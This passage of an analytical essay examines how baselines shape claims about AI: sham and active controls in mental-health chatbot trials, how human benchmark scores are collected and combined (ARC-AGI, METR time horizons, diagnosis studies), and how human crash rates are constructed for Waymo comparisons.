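A sham app can be so dull that participants realise they have the inferior version and stop opening it, which leaves the control group with little more than a waitlist would provide. A sham can also contain something that works. Recording one's mood every day might help on its own, and if both versions include it, the trial cannot detect that part of the real app's benefit.

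A sham version is harder to make for a chatbot than for other apps, because it has to hold a conversation, and a chatbot that responds kindly to a user's worries may already be giving support. Restricting it to neutral subjects such as sport or the weather would remove most of the support, but few people would then believe it was a treatment. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT was free to give the same advice as a therapy app, so it was not a sham. The trial tested whether a specialised design adds anything to a general chatbot, but it could not separate the benefit of talking to any chatbot from the placebo effect.

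An e-book, a common control in early chatbot trials, is a much weaker control than a sham. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) randomised 70 students to two weeks with Woebot, a scripted chatbot, or to an e-book. Woebot reduced depression more, with an effect size of 0.44. Unlike the e-book, Woebot offered up to 20 sessions and replied to what users typed. Participants also knew which one they had, so a good deal of the effect could be digital placebo.

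Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial of internet-based CBT for social anxiety in which either an AI system or a human provided the feedback. Participants expected to improve more with a human, yet anxiety fell almost as much with AI, which counts against a simple placebo explanation. But the result is weaker evidence for AI therapists than it may appear, because the online programme is itself an effective treatment when a therapist supports it. If the programme produces most of the improvement, who writes the feedback may make little difference.

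### When the active control does not help

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with 995 distressed university students in Israel. The researchers assigned 336 students to Kai (a chatbot that works inside ordinary messaging apps), 331 to face-to-face group therapy, and 328 to a waitlist. The group therapy is a demanding comparator on paper. Licensed psychologists led weekly 90-minute sessions and taught coping strategies similar to Kai's over the same 12 weeks, according to Dolan (2026) in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*.

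Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*, the press release for the trial, correctly reported that Kai "even outperformed human-led group therapy" in reducing anxiety. Because the trial also had a waitlist arm, readers can check how well the group therapy itself worked by subtracting Kai's advantage over group therapy from its advantage over the waitlist.

| Comparison | Extra reduction in anxiety, points (95% interval) | Extra gain in well-being, points (95% interval) |
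|---|---|---|
| Kai against waitlist | 2.15 (1.65 to 2.65) | 9.16 (6.14 to 12.18) |
| Kai against group therapy | 2.17 (1.67 to 2.67) | 5.72 (2.71 to 8.73) |
| Group therapy against waitlist, by subtraction | −0.02 | 3.44 |

Students in group therapy did no better on anxiety than students on the waitlist, and Dolan reports no significant difference between the two groups. Group therapy was therefore no harder for Kai to beat than the waitlist, and Kai's lead was almost the same over both. If group therapy had reduced anxiety by one point more than waiting did, Kai's lead over group therapy would have been about 1.15 points instead of 2.17.

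The trial cannot show why group therapy failed. In the HCPLive interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani points out that the study ran during a long period of stress and uncertainty in Israel, when a weekly group may not have been enough for some students. Kai was available at any hour, including when anxiety rose. She advises caution and says she would not describe the result as AI being "better than therapy".

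The result is still useful to a university choosing between Kai and this particular group course in similar conditions, because Kai helped anxious students more, whatever the reason. It is a poor guide to how Kai would compare with group therapy that works, and an even worse one to how it would compare with individual therapy.

The evidence for Kai is stronger on well-being. Group therapy appears to have raised well-being by about 3.4 points more than waiting did, and Kai raised it by 5.7 points more than group therapy. Kai's advantage was over a third smaller against group therapy than against the waitlist, but it was still clearly above zero. This result is closer to what people would take "outperformed group therapy" to mean, although the press release gave well-being less attention than anxiety.

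For depression, Kai beat the waitlist by 1.99 points (1.35 to 2.63), but after adjustment it did not differ from group therapy. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, apparently a companion paper on the same trial, found that group therapy reduced depression more than waiting did by the end of the 12 weeks. So of the two main symptoms, Kai clearly beat group therapy only on the one that group therapy had no effect on.

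The press release also reported, without a comparator, that about 58% of students who began with clinical levels of anxiety moved into the healthy range after using Kai. HCPLive gives the figures for the other groups as 14.4% for group therapy and 9.8% for the waitlist. The comparison strengthens the claim, because few students recovered without Kai. The 48-percentage-point gap between Kai and the waitlist looks much larger than a two-point difference on a scale of 0 to 21, perhaps because many students started just above the cut-off and could cross it with a small improvement.

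Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, and the university ran the study with the company. Kai has since cited the comparison with group therapy in a marketing release on PR Newswire about a quality badge. A poorly delivered control would have favoured the company's product, so these ties are a reason to want details of how many group sessions students attended and how closely the therapists followed the programme, though they do not invalidate a randomised trial.

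A better test may come from a second experiment in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*. That experiment compares Kai with individual counselling and a waitlist. The waitlist will again be important because it can show whether the counselling worked.

Claims that a chatbot is as good as human treatment need the same check. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of chatbots for young people, describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was no worse than a clinician-led CBT group at reducing depression. Two treatments can produce equal results because both work or because neither does, and a drop in depression scores since the start of the trial doesn't show which is true.

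### What the pooled trials show

Mental health apps in general tend to show smaller effects against active controls than against inactive ones such as waitlists. Firth, Torous and colleagues (2017), in *The efficacy of smartphone-based mental health interventions for depressive symptoms*, pooled 18 trials and found an effect of 0.56 (0.38 to 0.74) against inactive controls and 0.22 (0.10 to 0.33) against active ones. Linardon and colleagues (2024) later pooled 176 app trials with all kinds of control and found an average effect on depression of 0.28. Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Mobile phone-based interventions for mental health*, reviewed 14 meta-analyses and found that effects tended to be smaller, and the evidence weaker, when the comparators were more rigorous.

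The review of chatbots for young people lists effects on depression of 0.44 for Woebot compared with an e-book, 0.98 for another chatbot compared with a waitlist, and 1.53 for a third compared only with its users' starting scores, with no control group. We would expect this order if weaker baselines inflate effects, but the studies were small and tested different chatbots, so it could also be a coincidence.

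The meta-analyses of chatbots are much less clear. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials, including Therabot's, and found an average effect of 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59) on problems such as depression and anxiety. Effects were 0.20 larger against passive controls than against active ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.45). It fell to 0.07 after adjusting for the type of chatbot and whether a person assisted.

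This is weak evidence that the control arm makes no difference. The 0.20 difference has a standard error of 0.25, which implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.45 to 0.85. That range includes no difference, the gap of 0.32 that Cuijpers and colleagues found for psychotherapy, and gaps more than twice as large. Fourteen trials are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

The way Zhang and colleagues sorted the controls could also hide a difference between active and passive ones. Their active category includes routine care and continued school support as well as books and psychoeducation. Routine care can amount to very little, and grouping it with structured alternatives brings the average for active controls closer to the average for passive ones. The trials also varied widely. Some tested companions or therapy chatbots for distressed people, while others used AI to calm students'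 nerves about speaking English or to explain anaesthesia to patients before surgery. These differences could easily obscure the effect of the control arm. In the same data, chatbots designed mainly for social interaction had effects 0.78 larger than those designed for a specific task.

None of the 14 trials was at low risk of bias. Trials with clearly positive results seemed about 3.5 times as likely as the others to end up in the analysis, though correcting for this did not lower the average effect.

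A more recent meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 on average and had no detectable effect on anxiety. The effect on depression was largest in comparisons with books, the opposite of the expected pattern.

| Control arm | Trials | Effect on depression, d (95% interval) |
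|---|---|---|
| Book or e-book | 5 | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.76) |
| Waitlist | 3 | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) |
| Care as usual | 2 | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.39) |

The differences between the three rows were statistically significant (p = 0.02), but they are more plausibly explained by other differences between the trials than by the choice of control group. If the control group were the cause, giving people a book would leave them worse off than making them wait. Four of the five book trials tested students or other young people, and younger participants in this set of trials benefited much more than older ones (0.58 compared with 0.17). One of the three waitlist trials, a study in Malawi, had 487 participants, more than the other two combined, and its effect of only 0.07 pulled down the waitlist average.

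The controls in the book trials may also have been easy to beat, since a link to an e-book counts as an active control even if hardly anyone reads it. Judging how demanding these controls were would require data on how much time people spent on them, which the category "book" doesn't capture.

*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a review of trials with students, also covers comparators ranging from waitlists and leaflets to other chatbots. It lists each trial's comparator separately from the chatbot's design and treatment length. This is more useful than an average over all the trials because readers can see which of these features varied together across trials.

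Trials that randomise people from the same pool to several control arms avoid much of this confusion, because only the control changes. Kuta and colleagues' small trial is therefore informative about something that neither meta-analysis can address. Zhang and colleagues excluded any trial whose control group used a chatbot, so their average of 0.30 includes no comparison with the free chatbots that many people already have on their phones.

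## Human baselines: who was tested, under what conditions, and how scores were combined

When a company says that an AI system outperforms people, it is comparing the system to a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Whoever builds the test recruits these people, decides what they may see and use, and combines their answers into one score. Any of these choices can change the score by more than ten points, which may be more than the gap between the AI system and the people.

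### Who took the test

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models to sort uses of "they" in Reddit comments by whether the word meant several people, nobody in particular (as in "if anyone calls, tell them I'm out") or one specific person. Seven of the people were local students who had done well in linguistics classes. The others were crowdworkers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of these, 41 said they had expertise in English and 25 did not.

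The best model was Kimi K3, which got 94.5% right. Its lead depends on which people it is compared with.

| Human comparator | Accuracy | Kimi K3's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who claimed expertise | 68.5% | 26.0 points |
| Crowdworkers who did not | 69.0% | 25.5 points |
| Better half of the students and self-described experts, after screening | 78.5% | 16.0 points |
| Local students | 80.8% | 13.7 points |
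| Majority vote of the students and self-described experts | 86.2% | 8.3 points |
| Best single person | 95.7% | −1.2 points |

Kimi K3, the best model, beat the average of every human group, so the choice of group affects only the size of its lead. For a weaker model, the choice could determine whether the model appears to outperform people, since one with 75% accuracy would beat both sets of crowdworkers but lose to the students. The students' advantage over the crowdworkers is uncertain, because there were only seven students and the difference was not significant (p = 0.104).

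Hartmann asked whether a model could replace a student research assistant, and concluded that the Prolific crowdworkers were unlikely to be a suitable comparison. Those who claimed expertise scored about the same as those who did not, probably because Prolific's category "English language" did not make clear that it meant linguistics. A baseline of "experts" may therefore consist of people who only reported their own expertise.

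The best single person is also a poor comparator because each participant judged only 48 comments. On a set that small, chance alone moves the score of someone who is right 90% of the time by about 4 points either way, so the highest of 73 scores reflects luck as well as skill. That person may also have had a harder set than most, since the models did worse on it. The best model got 89.9% of those same comments right, nearly 6 points below the person's score.

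Some human baselines come from one or two people per task. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search, sort and compare it. People averaged 77.6 across 26 combinations of task and language, and the best model averaged 80.1. Two people did each English task, and one person did each task in another language. All were men aged 20 to 35 who worked with language technology.

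On one of these tasks, judging whether Arabic texts were positive or negative, the human score was 95.0 and the best model's was 77.5. If the annotator judged 40 texts, the low end of the range for such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 83% to 99%. That interval reflects chance variation in which texts were chosen, but not variation between Arabic speakers, because only one did the task.

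For claims about people in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a much broader sample, a demographically representative group of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. This percentage is more informative than a comparison with the average, since a system can beat the average person and still lose to a third of the sample. But a representative sample would be far too weak a baseline for a claim about replacing radiologists or tax lawyers, and most buyers of AI systems are asking about a particular job.

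### How the scores were combined

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs competitions on AI reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation's leaderboard lists a human panel at 100%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) has the heading "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2". Readers could mistake this for a claim that ordinary people get every puzzle right.

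The 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the nine or ten who tried it on average. A group can meet that standard even if its members each score much lower. Suppose ten people each solve a random half of the puzzles. The probability that fewer than two of them solve a given puzzle is 11 in 1,024, so the group would score about 99% while each member scored 50%.

ARC Prize also removed every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. The panel's 100% score therefore follows from how the puzzles were selected, and the testers' answers could not have lowered it. The rule lets some very hard puzzles through. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it.

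The technical report by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, gives several other figures for the same testing programme, which involved 407 people.

| Way of combining the results | Human score |
|---|---|
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |
| Successful attempts, averaged by puzzle | 75% |
| Successful attempts at individual test grids | 66% |
| The same, including puzzles that ARC Prize later rejected | 62% |
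| Evaluation puzzles only, estimated from a chart | About 50% |

The last row is the most relevant because AI systems compete on the evaluation puzzles, but the technical report does not state its figure. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates it from a chart showing that an average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in one of the evaluation sets. Dividing that by nine or ten testers gives 48% to 53%. The post suggests that the 75% figure is higher because it includes a large set of easier training puzzles.

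This estimate is plausible but rough. Chollet and colleagues say that between 2 and 10 people tried each puzzle. If the evaluation puzzles averaged eight testers each, the human score would be 60%. The post also cites a 60% figure from ARC Prize's website, which doesn't clearly state which puzzles the figure covers.

Even an accurate average would understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and skipped it was recorded as failing. Participants received a fixed fee for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle solved, so according to the forum post, they could earn the most by moving on quickly from anything difficult.

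AI systems now score well above the average human tester. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about level with that average, and Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the competition results released on 4 December, in which the top entry scored 91.25% and three other teams also exceeded 85%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard without a frontier model. It used a compressed open model running offline for twelve hours on four modest graphics chips.

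All these systems still look worse than people when compared with the panel's 100%, but that comparison sets one system against the pooled successes of a group. Pooling also raises AI scores. In a 2020 competition on the first version of the test, the best single entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49%. A comparison that keeps the two-person rule for humans should pool about ten AI attempts in the same way.

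The meaning of the human score also changed between versions of the test. For the first version, the leaderboard lists 98%, one person's score on all 100 hidden puzzles. The second version's 100% makes it look slightly easier for people, although its designers made it harder. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each puzzle in the first version's public sets to about ten online workers, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. The forum post gives the average worker's score on the public evaluation puzzles as 64%.

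When scores are combined across tasks, the mix of tasks can also determine who ranks first. In El Assadi and colleagues' comparison, the model with the best average was built mainly for English. Their results for individual languages differ from the overall ranking.

| Tasks | People | Best model overall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in English | 77.0 | 88.6 |
| 10 in Arabic, Danish, Norwegian or Russian | 78.7 | 66.7 |
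| All 26, weighted equally | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| English and other languages, weighted half each | 77.8 | 77.6 |

The model is well ahead in English and well behind in other languages. It leads by 2.5 points overall because 16 of the 26 tasks were in English, and the lead disappears if the English and non-English groups count equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but a company that needs to sort messages in Arabic should ignore both averages.

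ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC puzzles, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and the score depends on how few moves the player needs. ARC Prize first compared AI systems with the second-best human on each level. That baseline was demanding, because a different person could be second-best on every level, and one tester's lucky early guess could affect the scores. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player and a change to the maximum score for a level. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

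The human median covers only players who completed the level. In the foundation's table for its 25 public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). In one game, 2 of 14 players succeeded. Excluding players who didn't finish makes the human baseline stronger than the typical tester, which puts the AI system at a disadvantage. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model still used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The claim that it learns these games more efficiently than people is therefore stronger than the comparison with a median alone suggests.

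### Viewing time, memory and tools

The same people can produce quite different baselines under different conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people on 960 pairs of images and questions from ten published benchmarks. Participants saw some images for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, and others for as long as they liked. The question appeared either before or after the image.

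| Viewing condition | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds, question afterwards | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds, question first | 68.7% |
| Unlimited viewing, question afterwards | 75.8% |
| Unlimited viewing, question first | 81.0% |

The researchers gave the same questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen beat the people who had a glimpse and saw the question afterwards, but only six beat the people who read the question first and took their time. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so whether seven of the thirteen counted as better than human depended only on which group of people they were compared with.

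Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard, since a model normally receives the question along with an image that stays available. They warn against treating it as the limit of human ability. One of the ten benchmarks, V*, asks about small details in large pictures, and its creators reported human accuracy of 98.95%. Participants in the new study scored 60.6% on a sample of its questions in the most favourable condition. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The images had a fixed size and participants could not zoom in, so they may have been unable to see the details. A model that scored 80% on such questions would look far better than people by the new baseline, but far worse by the original one.

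Readers usually cannot tell which conditions applied. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline. Of the other 49, 28 did not state how many people took part, only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Many of the original studies may have been careful, and they were often meant only to show that people could do the tasks. The problem arises when somebody later uses the human score to claim that a model is superhuman.

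Memory is harder to match between people and models than viewing time. People playing ARC-AGI-3 remember what they tried a minute ago, but a language model may lose its earlier reasoning between moves unless the surrounding software keeps it. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning, it scored 99.9%.

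The standard set-up is useful for comparing models with one another because every company's model works under the same rules. The second set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people, since nobody wiped the human players' memories between moves. In that respect, the 62.7% score understates the model's ability. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar gap, scoring 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the second.

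ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with the ability to write and run its own programs, and the model built maze solvers and planners for particular games. The human players had no such tools, or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize says these results measure the model and its tools together. Nobody tested people with laptops, who would be the natural comparison.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, compared an AI system with 21 doctors who worked without tools they normally have. Both started with a short description of a difficult case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, was right in about 80% of cases, and in 85.5% when set up for maximum accuracy. The doctors averaged 20%.

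Microsoft did not allow the doctors to use search engines, reference works, colleagues or AI tools, because it wanted to compare the system with unaided human performance. The doctors were also generalists. The journal picks cases that are hard even for specialists, and in practice a generalist would refer many such patients. The result shows that the system was much better at these cases than a generalist working alone from memory, but not that it was four times as accurate as ordinary medical care.

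*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much the missing tools matter. Twenty clinicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses for cases from the same journal. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 33.6% of cases when they worked unaided and in 44.4% when they could search and use standard references. Google's language model, working alone, included it in 59.1%. Access to search and references therefore cut the model's lead from about 25 points to about 15.

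If tools helped Microsoft's doctors by a similar amount, the 60-point gap would shrink to roughly 50. This estimate is rough because the two studies scored answers differently, but the doctors' lack of references probably does not explain most of the gap. Later work also points to a real advantage for AI on such cases. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley et al., 2025) reports that o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 recent cases and among its top ten in 84%, ahead of a baseline of 20 physicians. No comparison of this kind tests specialists with access to colleagues and a library, the doctors most patients with a baffling illness would want.

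### Human time as a unit of measurement

The research nonprofit METR measures how long people take to complete a task and treats that time as the task's difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They paid skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's success to the human time.

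One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of 60 minutes and b equal to 1, a model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours.

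The horizon measures how long a task takes a person. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in a few minutes. It can't necessarily do everything a person can do in an hour, because success also depends on the kind of task.

Because h is measured in human time, slower people give the model a longer horizon. If everyone in the baseline had taken twice as long, the fitted h would have doubled with no change in the model's answers. The effect can be large. When METR compared two groups on problems from its own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code.

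If the same ratio applied to every task, a 60-minute horizon based on contractors would be 3 to 12 minutes based on maintainers. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the difference between the two baselines equals 16 to 29 months of progress.

That calculation probably exaggerates the problem for METR's main results. Most of its tasks are self-contained, so a skilled newcomer can start without learning a large body of code, and familiarity should be less of an advantage. Kwa and colleagues also found that the models' success on the repository problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A model working in an unfamiliar repository is in much the same position as a contractor. Kwa and colleagues suggest interpreting a horizon as the time a capable person with little background knowledge of the project would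 need.

For an employer, the relevant comparison may be with the person who already does the job. A one-hour time horizon suggests that a model can often do what a new contractor would do in an hour. The team's own engineer might do the same task in a few minutes, and may take longer than that to explain it to the model and check the result.

If all the human times were too long by the same factor, say five, every model's horizon would be five times too long, but the doubling time would not change. Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious. Most of the longest tasks in METR's collection have estimated human times, because paying skilled people for days of work is expensive and some would not finish. If those estimates were double the true times, the trend would look steeper than it is, because the horizons of the newest models could be up to twice too long while those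 of older models, which fail on long tasks, would stay about the same. Estimates that were too low would make progress look slower than it is.

The uncertainty was already large when models could do tasks of a few hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the sparsely measured end of the scale matters more.

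Critics such as Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis question whether human time is a sensible measure of difficulty for a machine. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time, while some things that people do at a glance have been hard for AI. METR points out in response that models succeed less often on its tasks as human time increases, so human time has predictive value there. It accepts that the horizon could be quite different for other kinds of work. The objection is strongest against people who quote a horizon as if it applied to jobs in general, and weaker against using it to track models on one fixed set of software tasks.

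Averaging only successful attempts is the same choice that ARC Prize made about its players. A task that one contractor finished in two hours and two others abandoned counts as a two-hour task. The people who gave up would probably have needed longer, so excluding them tends to lower the measured human times and understate the models' horizons. Using contractors who don't know the code has the opposite effect, and nobody knows whether the two roughly cancel out.

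### When the human answers are wrong

A human baseline can also make an AI system look weaker than it is, because people usually write the answer key and can make mistakes in it. Suppose a physicist writing the key makes a sign error in a long calculation that a model gets right. Graders using that key will mark the model wrong.

An error in a test's answer key limits the score of any system that does not make the same mistake. If 3 of 50 answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 94%, and a reader will assume that it got three wrong. Such errors matter much more now that the best systems solve nearly all of a test than when they solved a third of it, because most of the remaining "failures" may be errors in the key.

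Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it, because answers that match a faulty key stay marked correct. In a long physics calculation, this bias is probably small, since a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong result as the key by accident. With three possible labels, as in Hartmann's study, accidental matches are common, so reviewers would also need to recheck a sample of the answers marked correct.

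Faulty or arbitrary answer keys can also lower human baseline scores. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants treated them as referring to nobody in particular, a reading the rest of the instructions seemed to support. Accepting that reading would have raised the screened group's accuracy from 78.5% to 79.7%. Hartmann revised the categories in response to the participants' comments.

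In El Assadi and colleagues' study, two people sorted scientific papers into topics, and their groupings agreed no better than chance. Their average score against the official labels was 49.2 out of 100. The models scored higher on tasks of this kind, but when two competent people cannot agree on the answer, a higher score may mean only that a model has learned the habits of whoever assigned the official labels.

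## Human crash rates as the baseline for driverless cars

In tests of skill, the people who provide the human baseline at least attempt the same tasks as the AI system. But nobody sends human drivers on the same trips as driverless cars and counts their crashes, so researchers have to construct a human crash rate from police reports, insurance claims and estimates of how far people drive.

The best-known comparison comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

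### From crash counts to a percentage

The calculation needs two crash rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) / (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, 3.77 per million miles, there would have been about 1,023 crashes over the same distance, so the reduction is 82%.

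Chance variation in a count of 182 gives a range of roughly 79% to 85%. That range treats the human rate of 3.77 as exact, though Waymo knows its own crashes and mileage far better than anyone knows those of human drivers.

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates. The mileage estimates can be unstable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used similar data for Phoenix. The number of human drivers in police-reported crashes there fell from 111,012 in 2023 to 110,130 in 2024, but the crash rate rose by 22% because the estimated mileage dropped by nearly a fifth. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports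 mileage, though their checks showed little effect on the overall result.

### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, US regulators required driverless car companies to report even trivial contact. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it turns into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those.

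The choice of which crashes to count can reverse the result of a comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads involving driverless or supervised self-driving cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the crashes, over about 50 million miles.

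| Waymo crashes included | Crashes per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| 64 judged "yes" or "maybe" | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| 25 judged "yes" | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares Waymo's scrapes with human crashes serious enough for a police report. Teoh and colleagues use the second row as their main result and call their method conservative, but their own check only partly supports that. Police involvement appears in the records of 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. That adds up to about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its advantage would fall from 68% to 64%.

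A subtler mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company's fleet rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the comparable human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

### Crashes that people do not report

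To account for under-reporting, Teoh and colleagues removed minor driverless crashes, while Waymo adds an estimate of unreported human crashes. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo's correction amounts to dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%.

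Some correction is reasonable, because Waymo has to report every alleged injury, while crashes involving human drivers often go unreported. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it has no simple way to put a confidence interval on the correction.

Underreporting is worse for crashes that only damage property. Waymo cites both 60% and 69.7% as the share of these that goes unreported. Adjusting for the first figure would multiply the police-reported rate by 2.5, and adjusting for the second would multiply it by 3.3, so injury crashes are a much more reliable basis for comparison.

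Crashes that set off an airbag provide a useful check because Waymo applies no under-reporting correction to them. It still finds 0.29 such crashes per million miles for its cars, compared with 1.61 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%.

### City, street and type of road

Crash rates also depend on where people drive. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be a poor baseline for either city.

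Crash rates also vary within a city. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) describes Waymo's method of reweighting the human crash rate to match where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the fleet has 1.2 crashes per million miles, reweighting raises its estimated crash reduction from 57% to 75%.

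Teoh and colleagues used data from whole urban areas and did not reweight it. Dividing their human injury rates by 0.68 gives figures that readers can compare with Waymo's.

| City | Human rate from Teoh and colleagues, corrected for unreported crashes | Human rate from Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

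The two sources give similar human crash rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles but very different ones for San Francisco. This difference has a large effect on the headline figure because San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles Waymo drove but about 498 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars are supposed to have avoided. If the human rate in San Francisco were 1.87, Waymo's reduction there would be 64% instead of 90%.

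Waymo's figure is probably the closer of the two, because the urban area in the IIHS study includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city during the study period. Still, a gap of more than three times needs an independent explanation, particularly as Waymo's service area grows. The airbag figures are less sensitive to this problem, since the human rate Waymo uses for those crashes is only about one and a half times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

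Both sources leave out freeways, which is fair because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study. Freeways have no junctions and few pedestrians, so adding them to the human side alone would usually lower the human rate and make Waymo look worse. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human crashes happened on freeways. If freeways carried 40% of the miles, including them would lower the human rate from 4.06 to about 3.1 and Waymo's reduction from 68% to 59%. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides separate human rates for freeways and surface streets for use in later comparisons.

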